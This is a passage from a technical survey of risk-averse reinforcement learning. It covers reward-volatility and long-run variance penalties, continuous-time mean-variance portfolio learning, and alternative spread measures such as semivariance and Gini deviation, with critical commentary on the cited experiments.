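No round of this procedure can lower the score, for the same reason as above. When the policy is a neural network or another function with parameters θ, Zhang and colleagues prove that the scores converge and the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero if certain quantities stay bounded and the agent finds the best θ in every round. In their practical version, the agent takes one gradient step instead, which the theorem does not cover.

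Even with exact rounds, the agent can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Suppose that at every step it chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 2, with λ = 1. Always taking 2 is best, since it has a higher mean and no volatility. But an agent that starts by always taking 0 sets y to 0, and a reward of 2 then counts as 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent keeps taking 0. Starting with any y above 0.5 would have led it to the better policy.

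A search over y avoids this problem when the model is known. As with the total return, using a y within d of its best value lowers the score by at most λd². With rewards between 0 and 100 and λ = 0.1, trying the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 is guaranteed to give a score within 0.025 of the optimum. Each trial solves an ordinary MDP with the original states. Penalizing volatility therefore avoids the main computational obstacle of penalizing total-return variance, where the number of augmented states grows with the number of possible totals.

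### Long-run averages

Variance penalties on single rewards are older than the term reward volatility. In tasks that continue indefinitely without discounting, the usual goal is the average reward per step, ρ. The corresponding measure of risk is the steady-state or long-run variance,

lim (1/T) E[Σ (Rₜ − ρ)²] as T → ∞.

Discounted volatility is a special case of long-run variance. Zhang and colleagues note that a discounted task is equivalent to an average-reward task in which the process jumps back to its starting state with probability 1 − γ at each step, so their algorithm works for both. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) obtains essentially the same quantity by adding a discount factor to the long-run variance.

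The 1989 method of Filar, Kallenberg and Lee applies to this kind of variance and, as Gosavi notes, is a quadratic program. It searches over state and action frequencies that satisfy linear equations. The average reward ρ and the average squared reward are both linear in these frequencies, so the only quadratic term in the objective is λρ². Since this term is convex, the maximum lies at a corner of the feasible set, which corresponds to a deterministic policy.

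Early work also had to choose which average to measure deviations from. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* studies two definitions, one based on each run's own average and the other on the average over all runs. The two can give different results. If one coin toss fixes all rewards of a run at 0 or at 2, the rewards never deviate from that run's own average, but they always differ by 1 from the average over all runs. The definitions agree if every policy keeps returning to every state, because all runs then have the same long-run average.

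*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (Xia, 2020) makes this assumption and derives a formula for the difference between two policies' scores, which contains the same squared change in the mean as above. The resulting algorithm improves the policy in all states at once and converges to a local optimum. If all policies have the same average reward, the squared term is always zero and the algorithm finds the global optimum. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) finds the global optimum even when average rewards differ, by searching over y. Solving the problem for one value of y also rules out a set of worse policies, so the search does not have to try every value.

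Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh give an algorithm that maximizes the average reward under a cap on the long-run variance. The agent needs only the gradients of the average reward and the average squared reward. Both have the standard policy-gradient form and weight the states in the same way, so the agent can estimate them from one simulation of the current policy, whereas their algorithm for total-return variance also needs a second, perturbed policy. The updates of λ, the convergence guarantee and the traffic-signal results are similar to those of the discounted version.

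The variance of the total return is sometimes easier to minimize than the long-run criterion. In *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Xia (2017) fixes the mean discounted return from every state. The permitted actions in one state then do not depend on the choices in others, so ordinary dynamic programming can minimize the variance of the total. Fixing the long-run average reward does not generally make the permitted actions independent across states.

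### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, adding random noise to every action. They combined it with TD3, a leading algorithm for maximizing the mean return, and set y to the average of the last 10,000 rewards. After a million training steps with λ = 1, they measured the mean and variance of the total reward over 100 episodes. The table shows the changes relative to ordinary TD3, based on 10 training runs.

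| Task | Mean | Variance | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |

The penalty on the variance of single-step rewards clearly reduced the variance of the total in six tasks. In three of these, mean reward also fell by about half. A robot that did everything at half scale would have half the mean and a quarter of the variance, but the same Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratios rose, so the robots did become more consistent.

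Zhang and colleagues rank the methods by the mean minus the variance, which is less informative about the trade-off. In HalfCheetah this score improved by 99% while the variance fell by 98%, so the score consisted almost entirely of variance. The effect of λ was erratic. In Hopper, λ = 0.5 reduced the variance by 93% and raised the mean by 27%, while λ = 1 reduced the variance by only 71%. A weaker penalty should not reduce the variance more, and a fully trained TD3 agent should have the highest mean, so some of these differences probably come from incomplete training.

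The new method scored higher than TRVO in seven of the eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its use of TD3, since their version of TRVO used a different learning algorithm. The methods that penalize total-return variance learned almost nothing in any task, except that the 2018 block coordinate ascent algorithm did reasonably well in Reacher. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the noisy squared returns in the methods' updates, and argue that expanding the square to reduce the noise would take too much computation. But the baseline described in the previous section reduces the noise without expanding the square. The experiment shows that a volatility penalty is easy to combine with strong existing algorithms, but it doesn't show how well total-return methods could do with less noisy updates.

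### A goal bonus that looks like risk

*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that volatility is not a suitable substitute for total-return variance. If the policy, environment and rewards are deterministic, the total return never varies, but volatility is positive unless every reward is the same. Adding a fixed amount to the reward at one step changes the volatility without adding risk to the total return.

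In their example, a maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and the safe path reaches the goal after ten steps. If all eleven rewards count equally, a goal bonus of 10 gives a volatility of 10 and a bonus of 20 gives about 36.4, although both bonuses are certain. The volatility also depends on how the designer divides the reward between steps. Splitting the bonus of 20 into ten rewards of 2 along the path, with nothing at the goal, leaves the total unchanged but reduces the volatility to 0.08.

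In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, the bonus can turn into a punishment. For r = 20, λ = 0.1 and y = 0, the modified reward is

20 − 0.1 × 20² + 0 = −20.

Any reward above 1/λ + 2y becomes negative. An untrained agent often has a low or negative mean reward, which makes y small and the problem worse.

Luo and colleagues calculate the effect in the maze for λ = 0.2, γ = 0.999 and runs of at most 100 steps. An agent that starts by wandering has y ≈ −0.095, so a goal bonus of 20 counts as −60.7. The agent still heads for the goal, because wandering until time runs out is even worse. A bonus of 40 counts as −281.5, so the agent does better by avoiding the goal, which matches its failure in their experiment.

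A better starting value for y would not help. With the bonus of 40 and zero rewards after the run ends, the objective r̄ − λVar(R) is about −0.29 for the safe path and −0.11 for wandering. The objective ranks the policies in the wrong order, so even an algorithm that finds the global optimum would not choose the safe path. A smaller λ would correct the order, but the agent might then tolerate real risks elsewhere in the maze.

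### Tasks where the swings themselves do harm

The best reply is that designers sometimes want to avoid even predictable swings. The goal bonus in the maze is only a signal of success, so its sudden arrival harms nobody. But when the reward is a physical or financial flow, a sudden change can do harm even if everyone expects it. In Xia's 2020 study, an energy storage system smooths the output of wind power because fluctuations threaten the stability of the grid. High output in the evening does not make up for a shortfall in the morning. The variance of the total would not capture this problem, just as it does not for the trader with a daily loss limit.

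Penalizing volatility can also work well when the risk is confined to certain regions. Luo and colleagues concede that it naturally keeps an agent away from regions with noisy rewards.

For tasks in which only unpredictable swings matter, *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the reward at each step with the mean for that step, instead of one mean for all steps. With squared deviations, a bonus that arrives at the same step in every run adds nothing to the penalty. The bound on total-return variance still holds, by the same argument, and is often tighter. If the means are fixed, finding the best policy is again an ordinary problem with a modified reward. The paper also extends TRVO to the new measure.

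This change removes the objection only when the timing is certain. Suppose the agent reaches a goal worth 20 after ten steps in half of the runs and after twelve in the other half. Without discounting, the totals differ by only 2, but the reward at the eleventh step is either 20 or −1, so the measure still treats the bonus as risky. It also excludes the predictable swings that motivated Bisi and colleagues, so it assigns zero risk to both of their cycles.

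## Continuous-time mean-variance learning with exploration

Portfolio choice avoids many of the difficulties that mean-variance learning faces in general MDPs. If an investor can trade continuously and prices follow a standard random process, the best policy has an explicit formula, and a learning agent only has to learn its few parameters.

### The classical problem and its solution

An investor divides x₀ dollars between a stock and a savings account until a fixed date T. The account pays interest at rate r. Over a short time dt, the stock gains a fraction μdt on average, with a standard deviation of σ√dt, and its gains in separate periods are normal and independent. This price process, geometric Brownian motion, is the one in the Black–Scholes model of option prices. Let X be the investor's wealth after discounting for interest, so that money in the account stays constant. If she holds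 u dollars of stock, her wealth changes by

dX = u[(μ − r)dt + σdB],

where dB is a normal shock with mean zero and variance dt. She wants the lowest variance of final wealth X_T that is compatible with a required mean m.

Zhou and Li solved this problem in 2000. As Wang and Zhou (2019) recount in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, they used a form of the target-variable method, minimizing E[(X_T − a)²] for a fixed a, the peak of the quadratic utility, and then choosing the a that gives the required mean. The solution is

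u = ((μ − r)/σ²)(a − X), with a = m + (m − x₀)/(e^(hT) − 1),

where h = ((μ − r)/σ)².

Suppose she starts with 1,000 dollars and wants a mean of 1,050 after one year, with μ = 10%, r = 2% and σ = 20%. Then h = 0.16 and a is about 1,338, so she first puts 676 dollars into the stock. If her wealth rises to 1,100, she cuts this to 476, and if it falls to 900, she raises it to 876. Her final wealth has a standard deviation of 120 dollars. Holding 625 dollars of stock throughout would give the same mean with a standard deviation of 125.

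The advantage of adjusting the investment to current wealth grows with h. The Sharpe ratio of the gain over x₀ is √(e^(hT) − 1) under the best policy and √(hT) under a constant investment.

The investor needs estimates of μ and σ to use the formula. Frequent observations make σ easy to estimate but hardly help with μ, because the average gain over a period depends mainly on the first and last prices. With σ = 20%, estimating μ with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 100 years of prices.

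### A normal distribution of investments

Wang and Zhou let the agent draw u at random from a probability density π. They reward the density's entropy, −∫π(u) ln π(u)du, which is larger when the density is more spread out. The agent minimizes the expected value of

(X_T − a)² − τ × (total entropy between 0 and T).

The weight τ is called the temperature, and a higher temperature leads to more exploration.

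Let V(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t with wealth x, and let V′ and V″ be its slope and curvature in x. Holding u dollars of stock for a short time dt contributes c(u)dt to the expected change in V, where

c(u) = (μ − r)uV′ + ½σ²u²V″.

The agent therefore chooses the density with the lowest average of c(u) + τ ln π(u). Without the second term, it would always pick the u with the lowest c(u). With it, the best density is proportional to exp(−c(u)/τ), which is a normal distribution because c is quadratic in u. V turns out to be (x − a)²e^(−h(T − t)) plus a term that depends only on time. The normal distribution then has

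- mean ((μ − r)/σ²)(a − X), and
- variance (τ/(2σ²))e^(h(T − t)).

The mean is the classical investment and does not depend on the temperature. The variance does not depend on wealth. In the example with τ = 800, the standard deviation of the investment is 108 dollars at the start of the year and 100 at the end.

This exploration leaves mean final wealth unchanged and adds τT/2 to its variance, whatever the required mean is. Here it adds 400 squared dollars, which raises the standard deviation of final wealth from 120.0 to 121.7. Like λ, the temperature τ depends on the unit of money, so an agent that counts in cents needs a τ 10,000 times as large for the same behavior.

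Mathematically, exploration declines because random bets made later add more to the variance of final wealth. If a random bet pays off early, the agent invests less afterwards, and on average only a fraction e^(−h(T − t)) of the extra wealth remains at the end. Near the deadline, the agent has little time to make this correction. Wang and Zhou instead explain the decline by saying that the agent learns about the market as time passes and has to perform by the deadline. But the formula takes μ and σ as given, and nothing the agent observes during the run affects the policy's variance.

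### Learning from simulated years

Wang and Zhou also prove a policy improvement theorem. Replacing any suitable policy, with expected cost V, by a normal policy with mean −((μ − r)/σ²)V′/V″ and variance τ/(σ²V″) does not raise the expected cost at any time or level of wealth. If the initial policy is normal, with a mean proportional to a − X and a variance that changes exponentially with the remaining time, two such updates reach the optimum. The first corrects the mean, because V is a parabola centered on a. The curvature of V still reflects the old policy, so the variance is correct only after the second update.

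This calculation requires the market's parameters. Their learning algorithm, called EMV for exploratory mean-variance, replaces it with three updates:

1. **Evaluation.** The agent describes V by a formula with the right shape and a few adjustable parameters. It changes them to reduce the squared TD errors along a simulated run.
2. **Improvement.** It uses the new parameters in the formula for the normal policy.
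3. **Required mean.** After every ten runs, it lowers a if average final wealth was above m and raises a if it was below.

Wang and Zhou tested EMV in 28 simulated markets, with μ between −50% and 50% and σ between 10% and 40%. The agent started with wealth 1, traded daily for a year and aimed for a mean final wealth of 1.4. Training took 20,000 runs at τ = 2. They compared EMV with two baselines. One estimated μ and σ by maximum likelihood and inserted the estimates into the classical formula. The other was DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses neural networks for the policy and its value.

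EMV's Sharpe ratio was higher than maximum likelihood's in all 28 markets and higher than DDPG's in 23. EMV trained in under ten seconds on a laptop, while DDPG took about three hours and sometimes went bankrupt. The table shows the Sharpe ratios in five markets, along with those of a constant investment and of the best policy with continuous trading, calculated from the formulas above.

| μ, σ | Constant investment | Best policy | EMV | Maximum likelihood | DDPG |
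|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 30%, 10% | 2.80 | 50.4 | 2.79 | 0.74 | −2.41 |
| 30%, 20% | 1.40 | 2.47 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| 30%, 30% | 0.93 | 1.18 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| 50%, 20% | 2.40 | 17.8 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.50 |

EMV performed almost exactly like a constant investment. In all 28 markets, its Sharpe ratio was within 0.17 of that of a fixed position in the stock, held short if the stock was falling. Daily trading lowers the best possible ratio only slightly, so EMV apparently failed to learn the benefit of adjusting its investment as wealth changes. Wang and Zhou say that tuning the algorithm for each market would bring the ratio close to its theoretical maximum.

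The variances are also inconsistent with the theory. Exploration at τ = 2 should add 1 to the variance of final wealth, but the total variance was below 1 in 27 of the markets. The agent must have explored much less than the formula requires, or not at all. One learned parameter controls both how much the agent explores and how strongly it reacts to wealth, so a very low value would explain both results.

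The comparison with maximum likelihood was also uneven, because that baseline used only the latest 100 daily prices, while EMV learned from 20,000 years of prices in an unchanging market. At σ = 20%, 100 daily prices give an estimate of μ with a standard error of about 32 percentage points. With the same data as EMV, the baseline could have estimated μ to within a fraction of a percentage point.

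### Learning without estimating the market

*Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Jia and Zhou, 2024) replaces EMV's evaluation step, which minimizes the squared TD error. Even a correct estimate of V moves with the stock price, and over very short steps these movements dominate the TD error. Minimizing its square therefore mainly makes the estimate less volatile, not more accurate. Once the entropy cost is added, a correct estimate should be a martingale, meaning that its expected change is zero given everything observed so far.

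The new algorithm multiplies each change by a quantity the agent already knows and adjusts the parameters until the products average zero. A similar condition gives the policy gradient, and a third condition sets the mean of final wealth to m. All three conditions use only observed prices and wealth. The general approach also lets interest rates, average returns and volatility depend on observable factors, as long as prices and factors move continuously.

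For a market with several stocks and no such factors, Huang and colleagues use a normal policy with mean φ(a − X), where φ contains one number for each stock. With a single stock, the correct φ is (μ − r)/σ². The agent learns φ directly instead of calculating it from noisy estimates. This matters with many stocks because the classical formula inverts a matrix of estimated covariances, which can greatly amplify their errors.

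Learning φ directly doesn't remove the shortage of information about average returns. For a single stock, anyone who knew φ could calculate μ, because σ is easy to estimate. An accurate estimate of φ therefore requires about as much data as an accurate estimate of μ.

Huang and colleagues also question the need for exploration. A small investor's trades do not affect prices, so she can calculate what any other portfolio would have earned without buying it. Randomizing her trades gives her no extra information and raises the variance of her final wealth without changing its mean. The algorithm therefore trains on randomized hypothetical portfolios but trades the mean portfolio of the distribution.

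Training still needs some randomness, because the method for estimating the policy gradient works only for randomized policies. Too little randomness makes the updates very noisy, and too much adds noise through the random investments. An investor large enough to move prices would also have a reason to explore, because she would see how the market reacts only to the trades she makes.

### A regret bound for the Sharpe ratio

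Regret is an agent's total shortfall from the best policy during learning. Huang and colleagues measure it by the Sharpe ratio of the policy without randomization. They prove that the expected regret over N training runs is at most of order √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per run falls roughly like 1/√N. They describe this as the first such result for a model-free algorithm in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio choice.

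The bound assumes a Black–Scholes market with constant parameters and excludes the error from trading at discrete times. It is also of little use for realistic amounts of data. To control the updates, the theorem limits the size of φ after n runs to the larger of 1 and the eighth root of log log n. In the example above, the correct φ is 2, and the limit would reach 2 only when the number of runs had more than 10¹¹⁰ digits. A practical implementation needs wider limits.

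### Portfolios from the S&P 500

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm, CTRL, on US stock prices. They drew 100 random portfolios of ten stocks from 300 S&P 500 companies that had been listed continuously from 1990 to 2020. Each strategy used data from the 1990s for training or estimation, then traded monthly from 2000 to 2020 while continuing to update. CTRL had a target return of 15% a year and a planning horizon of one month. The study compared it with 13 alternatives, six of which appear here.

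| Strategy | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Bankrupt portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 12.2% | 23.2% | 0.53 | 62% | 0% |
| Equal weights | 10.3% | 21.8% | 0.48 | 59% | 0% |
| Minimum variance | 8.9% | 18.3% | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| Single-period mean-variance | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.30 | 44% | 0% |
| Continuous-time formula with estimates | −6.8% | 122.3% | 0.08 | 83% | 39% |
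| PPO, a deep learning method | 4.9% | 15.6% | 0.30 | 45% | 0% |
| S&P 500 index | 4.1% | 18.9% | 0.22 | 57% | – |

CTRL had the highest return and Sharpe ratio of all the strategies. It also recovered fastest from its largest fall, taking 521 trading days on average, compared with 544 for equal weights and 1,021 for the index. With trading costs of 0.5%, it still had a return of 11.8% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.51. It did especially well in the weak market of 2000 to 2010. In the following decade, several other methods had higher Sharpe ratios, though they took much more concentrated positions.

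The clearest result is that the classical formula with estimated parameters bankrupted 39 of the 100 portfolios. At one point it put more than 15 times an investor's wealth into a single stock. CTRL never put more than 19% into one stock and hardly sold short, although the test allowed it.

The evidence that CTRL beats simple rules is weaker. It ended with more money than equal weights in 70 of the 100 portfolios, but all the portfolios were drawn from the same companies and the same 20 years. The comparison therefore shows how much the choice of stocks matters but doesn't test whether the ranking would hold in another period. Over 20 years, the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio is about 0.22. The difference between the Sharpe ratios of two similar portfolios has a smaller standard error because their returns move together, but the difference here is only 0.05.

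The choice of companies also used information from the future, since an investor in 2000 could not have known which companies would still be listed in 2020. Leaving out those that failed or were taken over makes stock-picking strategies look better than they would have been, especially compared with the index. The index return also matches the growth of the S&P 500 without dividends, whereas the stock returns include them.

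With a one-month horizon, the study hardly tests long-term precommitment. At h = 0.16 a year, the best squared Sharpe ratio over one month is less than 1% higher than that of a constant investment. CTRL then starts a new plan each month, whatever happened in the last one.

### Learning an equilibrium policy

All these algorithms learn precommitted policies. An investor who cannot commit needs an equilibrium policy, from which no later self wants to deviate. With a constant λ, she holds

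(μ − r)/(2λσ²)

dollars of stock, measured in end-date money, at every level of wealth. In the example, the precommitted plan with a mean of 1,050 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.0017. An equilibrium investor with this coefficient, applied to discounted wealth, holds 576 dollars throughout.

Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, give the randomized version, which is again a normal distribution. Its mean is the amount above and its variance is τ/(2λσ²), both in end-date money. Exploration does not decline here, which supports the earlier explanation. The equilibrium investor never offsets early luck with later trades, so a random bet carries the same penalty at any time.

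Dai, Dong and Jia (2023) developed a policy iteration method for the mean-variance case. It assumes a known model and repeatedly updates the mean and variance of a normally distributed policy. The usual convergence proof does not apply because the updates need not improve the policy. Dai et al. proved convergence only when the starting policy is close enough to the equilibrium. This is hard to ensure if the equilibrium is unknown.

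Huang and colleagues removed this restriction for another class of problems by tracking the distance between successive results instead of the score. The error after n updates is at most a constant times (3/4)ⁿ, so the updates must converge to an equilibrium, even if none is known in advance. The theorem covers several sources of time inconsistency and allows any sufficiently smooth initial guess. But it requires a known model with bounded rewards, and actions may affect only the average direction of change, not its randomness. The theorem therefore does not cover the portfolio problem, where buying more stock makes wealth more volatile.

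Guo and colleagues avoid randomized policies, partly because a small entropy reward could still move the equilibrium. Nobody has yet proved for problems like portfolio choice that this effect vanishes as the temperature goes to zero. Their algorithm alternates between two tasks:

- Given an estimate of expected final wealth from each state, it turns the objective into an ordinary reward and improves the policy by gradient steps.
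- Given the new policy, it updates the estimate of expected final wealth.

In the portfolio problem, this reward includes the penalty on each small step's variance that Björk and Murgoci had described. The agent explores by making small random changes to its chosen investment. Guo and colleagues prove that the second task converges for a fixed policy, but not that the whole algorithm finds an equilibrium.

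The algorithm was tested on simulated prices with μ = 10%, r = 2%, σ = 30% and λ = 1. After 10,000 one-year runs, the learned policy was close to the true equilibrium. In this market and a second one, the algorithm was on average more accurate than a method with randomized policies, and less sensitive to the amount of exploration. This was an easy test, because the algorithm already had the exact form of the solution and had to learn only two numbers for the policy.

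### What the formulas depend on

The explicit solutions require wealth to change in proportion to the amount invested and the objective to be quadratic in final wealth. The cost function V then stays quadratic in wealth, with a single known optimum, however the price moves. The agent can therefore find the global optimum, while in a general MDP it may stop at a local one.

Even for portfolios, the simple solution fails when trading is restricted. A normal distribution gives some probability to short selling and to borrowing arbitrarily large sums. If the investor is not allowed to do either, the entropy reward leads to a truncated normal distribution at each moment, and V is generally no longer a parabola. Trading costs cause a similar problem because the classical policy changes its position at every moment.

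The precommitted formula also requires lenders to accept large losses. In the example, an investor whose wealth has fallen to 500 dollars should hold 1,676 dollars of stock, more than three times her wealth. In the model, she can keep trading even with negative wealth, whereas a real broker would close the account.

With continuous prices and no exploration, the investor stops buying as her wealth approaches the peak a, and her wealth never passes it. A jump in the price can carry her past the peak. Exploration can too, because the random part of the investment does not shrink near the peak. Under this objective, she does best beyond the peak by losing money. At 1,400 dollars, for example, her best position under it is to sell short 124 dollars of a rising stock. A monotone criterion would let her set the surplus aside, but it would replace the parabola on which these algorithms rely.

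Some of the learning methods may still work when prices jump. In the S&P 500 study, Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Gao and co-authors that algorithms designed for continuous prices also apply to processes with jumps, and can be used without knowing which kind of process is present. The regret bound in Huang and colleagues' study does not cover jumps or changing volatility.

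## Other measures of spread and what they repair

Variance has two faults as a measure of risk. It penalizes a return above the mean as much as one equally far below it, and a large enough gain lowers the score E[G] − λVar(G). A designer can instead subtract from the mean a measure of spread that repairs one or both of these faults.

### Nine measures and two gambles

A measure of variability quantifies the spread of a random quantity. It is zero for a constant and doesn't change when a constant is added to the quantity. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine such measures. The table below applies them to two gambles, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. The long shot loses 1 dollar nine times in ten and otherwise wins 9 dollars. The rare loss wins 1 dollar nine times in ten and otherwise loses 9 dollars.

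In the definitions, m is the mean of X, and X′ is an independent second draw from the same distribution. The last column gives the largest λ at which improving an outcome never lowers the objective m − λ × (measure of spread).

| Measure | Definition | Long shot | Rare loss | Largest safe λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | E[(X − m)²] | 9 | 9 | none |
| Standard deviation | square root of the variance | 3 | 3 | none |
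| Semivariance | E[min(0, X − m)²] | 0.9 | 8.1 | none |
| Semideviation | square root of the semivariance | 0.95 | 2.85 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | E\|X − m\| | 1.8 | 1.8 | ½ |
| Mean-median deviation | E\|X − median\| | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gini deviation | ½E\|X − X′\| | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Interquantile range | 80% quantile minus 20% quantile | 0 | 0 | none |
| CVaR deviation | m minus the average of the worst 20% | 1 | 4 | 1 |

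The 80% quantile is the value that X stays at or below in 80% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in a given worst fraction of cases. For the rare loss, half of the worst fifth of cases are losses of 9 and half are gains of 1. Their average is −4, so the CVaR deviation is 4.

Only semivariance, semideviation and CVaR deviation are larger for the rare loss, which is the more dangerous gamble. The Gini deviation is the same for both gambles, so it does not repair the first fault. The interquantile range is 0 for both because it misses the rare outcome, but it rises to 10 for both if the designer uses the 5% and 95% quantiles instead.

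All the measures except variance and semivariance grow in proportion to the rewards, so their λ has no units.

A measure of variability is coherent if it scales proportionally and the spread of a sum never exceeds the sum of the spreads. Coherence does not guarantee monotonicity, since the standard deviation is coherent but has no safe λ. Luo and colleagues write that CVaR deviation is coherent only when it measures the upper tail. This is a mistake, because the lower-tail deviation of X is the upper-tail deviation of −X.

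### Why semivariance still penalizes gains

Semivariance counts only outcomes below the mean, so one might expect it never to penalize a gain. But a larger gain also raises the mean, and every outcome below the mean then falls further short of it. If an outcome above the mean has probability p and rises slightly, the score changes at the rate

p[1 − 2λE[max(0, m − X)]]

per dollar. The expectation is the average shortfall below the mean. Once it exceeds 1/(2λ), further gains lower the score.

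The free lottery ticket, which pays M with probability p and otherwise nothing, has a semivariance of p²(1 − p)M². Its score is

pM[1 − λp(1 − p)M],

which falls below zero once M exceeds 1/(λp(1 − p)). For λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the limit is 40 dollars, compared with 20 under a variance penalty. This is no real improvement, because the semivariance of a symmetric payoff is half its variance. If the designer doubles λ to make the penalties equally strong, the limit is 20 dollars again.

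Semivariance handles long shots better than variance does. For a ticket that wins once in a hundred draws, the limit on the prize at λ = 0.1 rises from about 10 dollars to about 1,010 dollars.

### Why Gini deviation is safe up to λ = 1

Let q(α) be the quantile at level α, so that q(0.8) is the 80% quantile. The mean is the average of q(α) over all levels from 0 to 1. The Gini deviation is the same average with weights 2α − 1, which are negative for outcomes below the median and positive above it. Therefore

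E[X] − λ × Gini deviation = ∫₀¹ [1 − λ(2α − 1)] q(α) dα.

The weight is 1 + λ for the worst outcomes, 1 at the median and 1 − λ for the best. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative. Improving an outcome never lowers a quantile, so it cannot lower the score. The ticket, for example, scores pM[1 − λ(1 − p)], which is positive for every prize.

At λ = 1 the score has a simple meaning. It is the average of the lower of two independent draws, because

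min(X, X′) = (X + X′)/2 − |X − X′|/2.

Similar arguments give the other limits. For CVaR deviation, the score is (1 − λ)E[X] + λCVaR, and both parts rise with X. For mean-median deviation, outcomes below the median have weight 1 + λ and those above it have weight 1 − λ. When an outcome above the mean improves, the semideviation rises at most as fast as the mean, while the mean absolute deviation can rise almost twice as fast as the mean.

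Penalizing the interquantile range can make a better option score lower, however small λ is. A ticket with a 20% chance of winning has a range of 0, while one with a 21% chance has a range of M. The second ticket is better but scores lower for any λ above 0.01. A smaller increase in the chance of winning gives the same result for a smaller λ.

In the workshop, the fast policy returns 40 or 22 dollars and the slow policy returns 28. The Gini deviation of the fast policy is 4.50, so the slow policy scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3. This threshold is about 0.47 with semideviation and 1/3 with mean absolute deviation or CVaR deviation. All these values are safe, but keeping λ in the safe range limits how much average return the agent will give up to reduce spread. If the fast policy earned over 4.50 dollars more than the slow policy on average, with the same spread, it would score higher at every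 safe λ under the Gini penalty.

### A learning algorithm for semivariance

*Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Ma and colleagues, introduced semivariance to reinforcement learning in 2022. It applies the measure to single-step rewards in tasks that continue indefinitely, which gives a version of reward volatility that counts only rewards below the average. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two cycles of rewards, (1, 1, −2) and (−1, −1, 2). Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 2, but their semivariances are 4/3 and 2/3, so the agent prefers the second.

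Their algorithm replaces the reward R with

(1 − 2λd)R − λ min(0, R − ρ)²,

where ρ is the average reward under the current policy and d is the average shortfall below ρ. The agent estimates ρ and d, improves its policy a little for this reward, and then estimates them again.

The factor 1 − 2λd accounts for the effect of the mean on the shortfalls. Semivariance counts only negative deviations, so a higher mean makes the penalty larger. A variance penalty needs no such correction, because deviations in both directions average to zero. If d exceeds 1/(2λ), the same limit as before, the factor turns negative and the algorithm favors lower rewards among those above the average.

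Ma and colleagues tested the correction on a task with one state and three actions. An agent that used it improved the mean-semivariance objective, while an agent that maximized R − λ min(0, R − ρ)² did not find the right policy.

Large policy changes are riskier with a semivariance penalty than with a volatility penalty, because the shift in the mean can help or hurt the true score. Under a volatility penalty, a new policy that improves the modified reward always improves the true score as well. Ma and colleagues therefore limit how far each update can move the action probabilities, and prove a lower bound on the resulting change in the score.

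In a portfolio task with two independent assets and cash, the semivariance penalty led to a higher mean than the variance penalty at every λ tested. This is partly because the semivariance penalty is weaker, but the mean was still higher after λ was doubled.

They also trained a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d, which lost 10 points whenever it fell. Without added noise, an agent with λ = 0.1 had about the same average reward as an unpenalized agent and a lower semivariance. With noise, the penalized robots took smaller steps as λ increased and avoided unsafe positions, while the unpenalized one risked a fall to earn larger rewards. This is a more realistic test than adding noise to the reward in one region, because the robot's own movements cause the loss. However, Ma and colleagues based the comparison with noise on typical agents, which they observed for 1,000 steps each.

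### A policy gradient for Gini deviation

In their 2023 study, Luo and colleagues replaced the variance of the total return with its Gini deviation. They considered the gradient hard to obtain from the original definition and derived it from the quantile formula instead. But the likelihood-ratio method also gives it directly. If G and G′ are the returns of two independent runs with scores Z and Z′, then

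∇(½E|G − G′|) = ½E[|G − G′|(Z + Z′)] = E[|G − G′|Z],

since the two runs are interchangeable. With a batch of n runs, the agent can therefore use the update

θ ← θ + (β/n) Σ [Gᵢ − λDᵢ]Zᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the average distance between Gᵢ and the returns of the other runs. The estimator in the 2023 study sorts the runs by return and is slightly biased. The 2025 study replaced it with an unbiased one, which equals the average of DᵢZᵢ apart from terms that average zero.

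Adding the same amount to every return does not change the distances between them, so a large guaranteed bonus adds no noise to the risk term. The same is true for variance when its gradient is written using these distances, as E[(G − G′)²Z]. Gini deviation's remaining advantage is that it doesn't square the distances, so a single unusual run has less influence on the update.

Both studies also state that the variance is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation. This cannot be right, because the variance is in squared dollars and the Gini deviation is in dollars. The inequality holds for the standard deviation. For example, two independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so the Gini deviation is half that, or 1/6, and √3 times the Gini deviation is about 0.289. The standard deviation exactly equals this product, but the variance is only about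 0.083.

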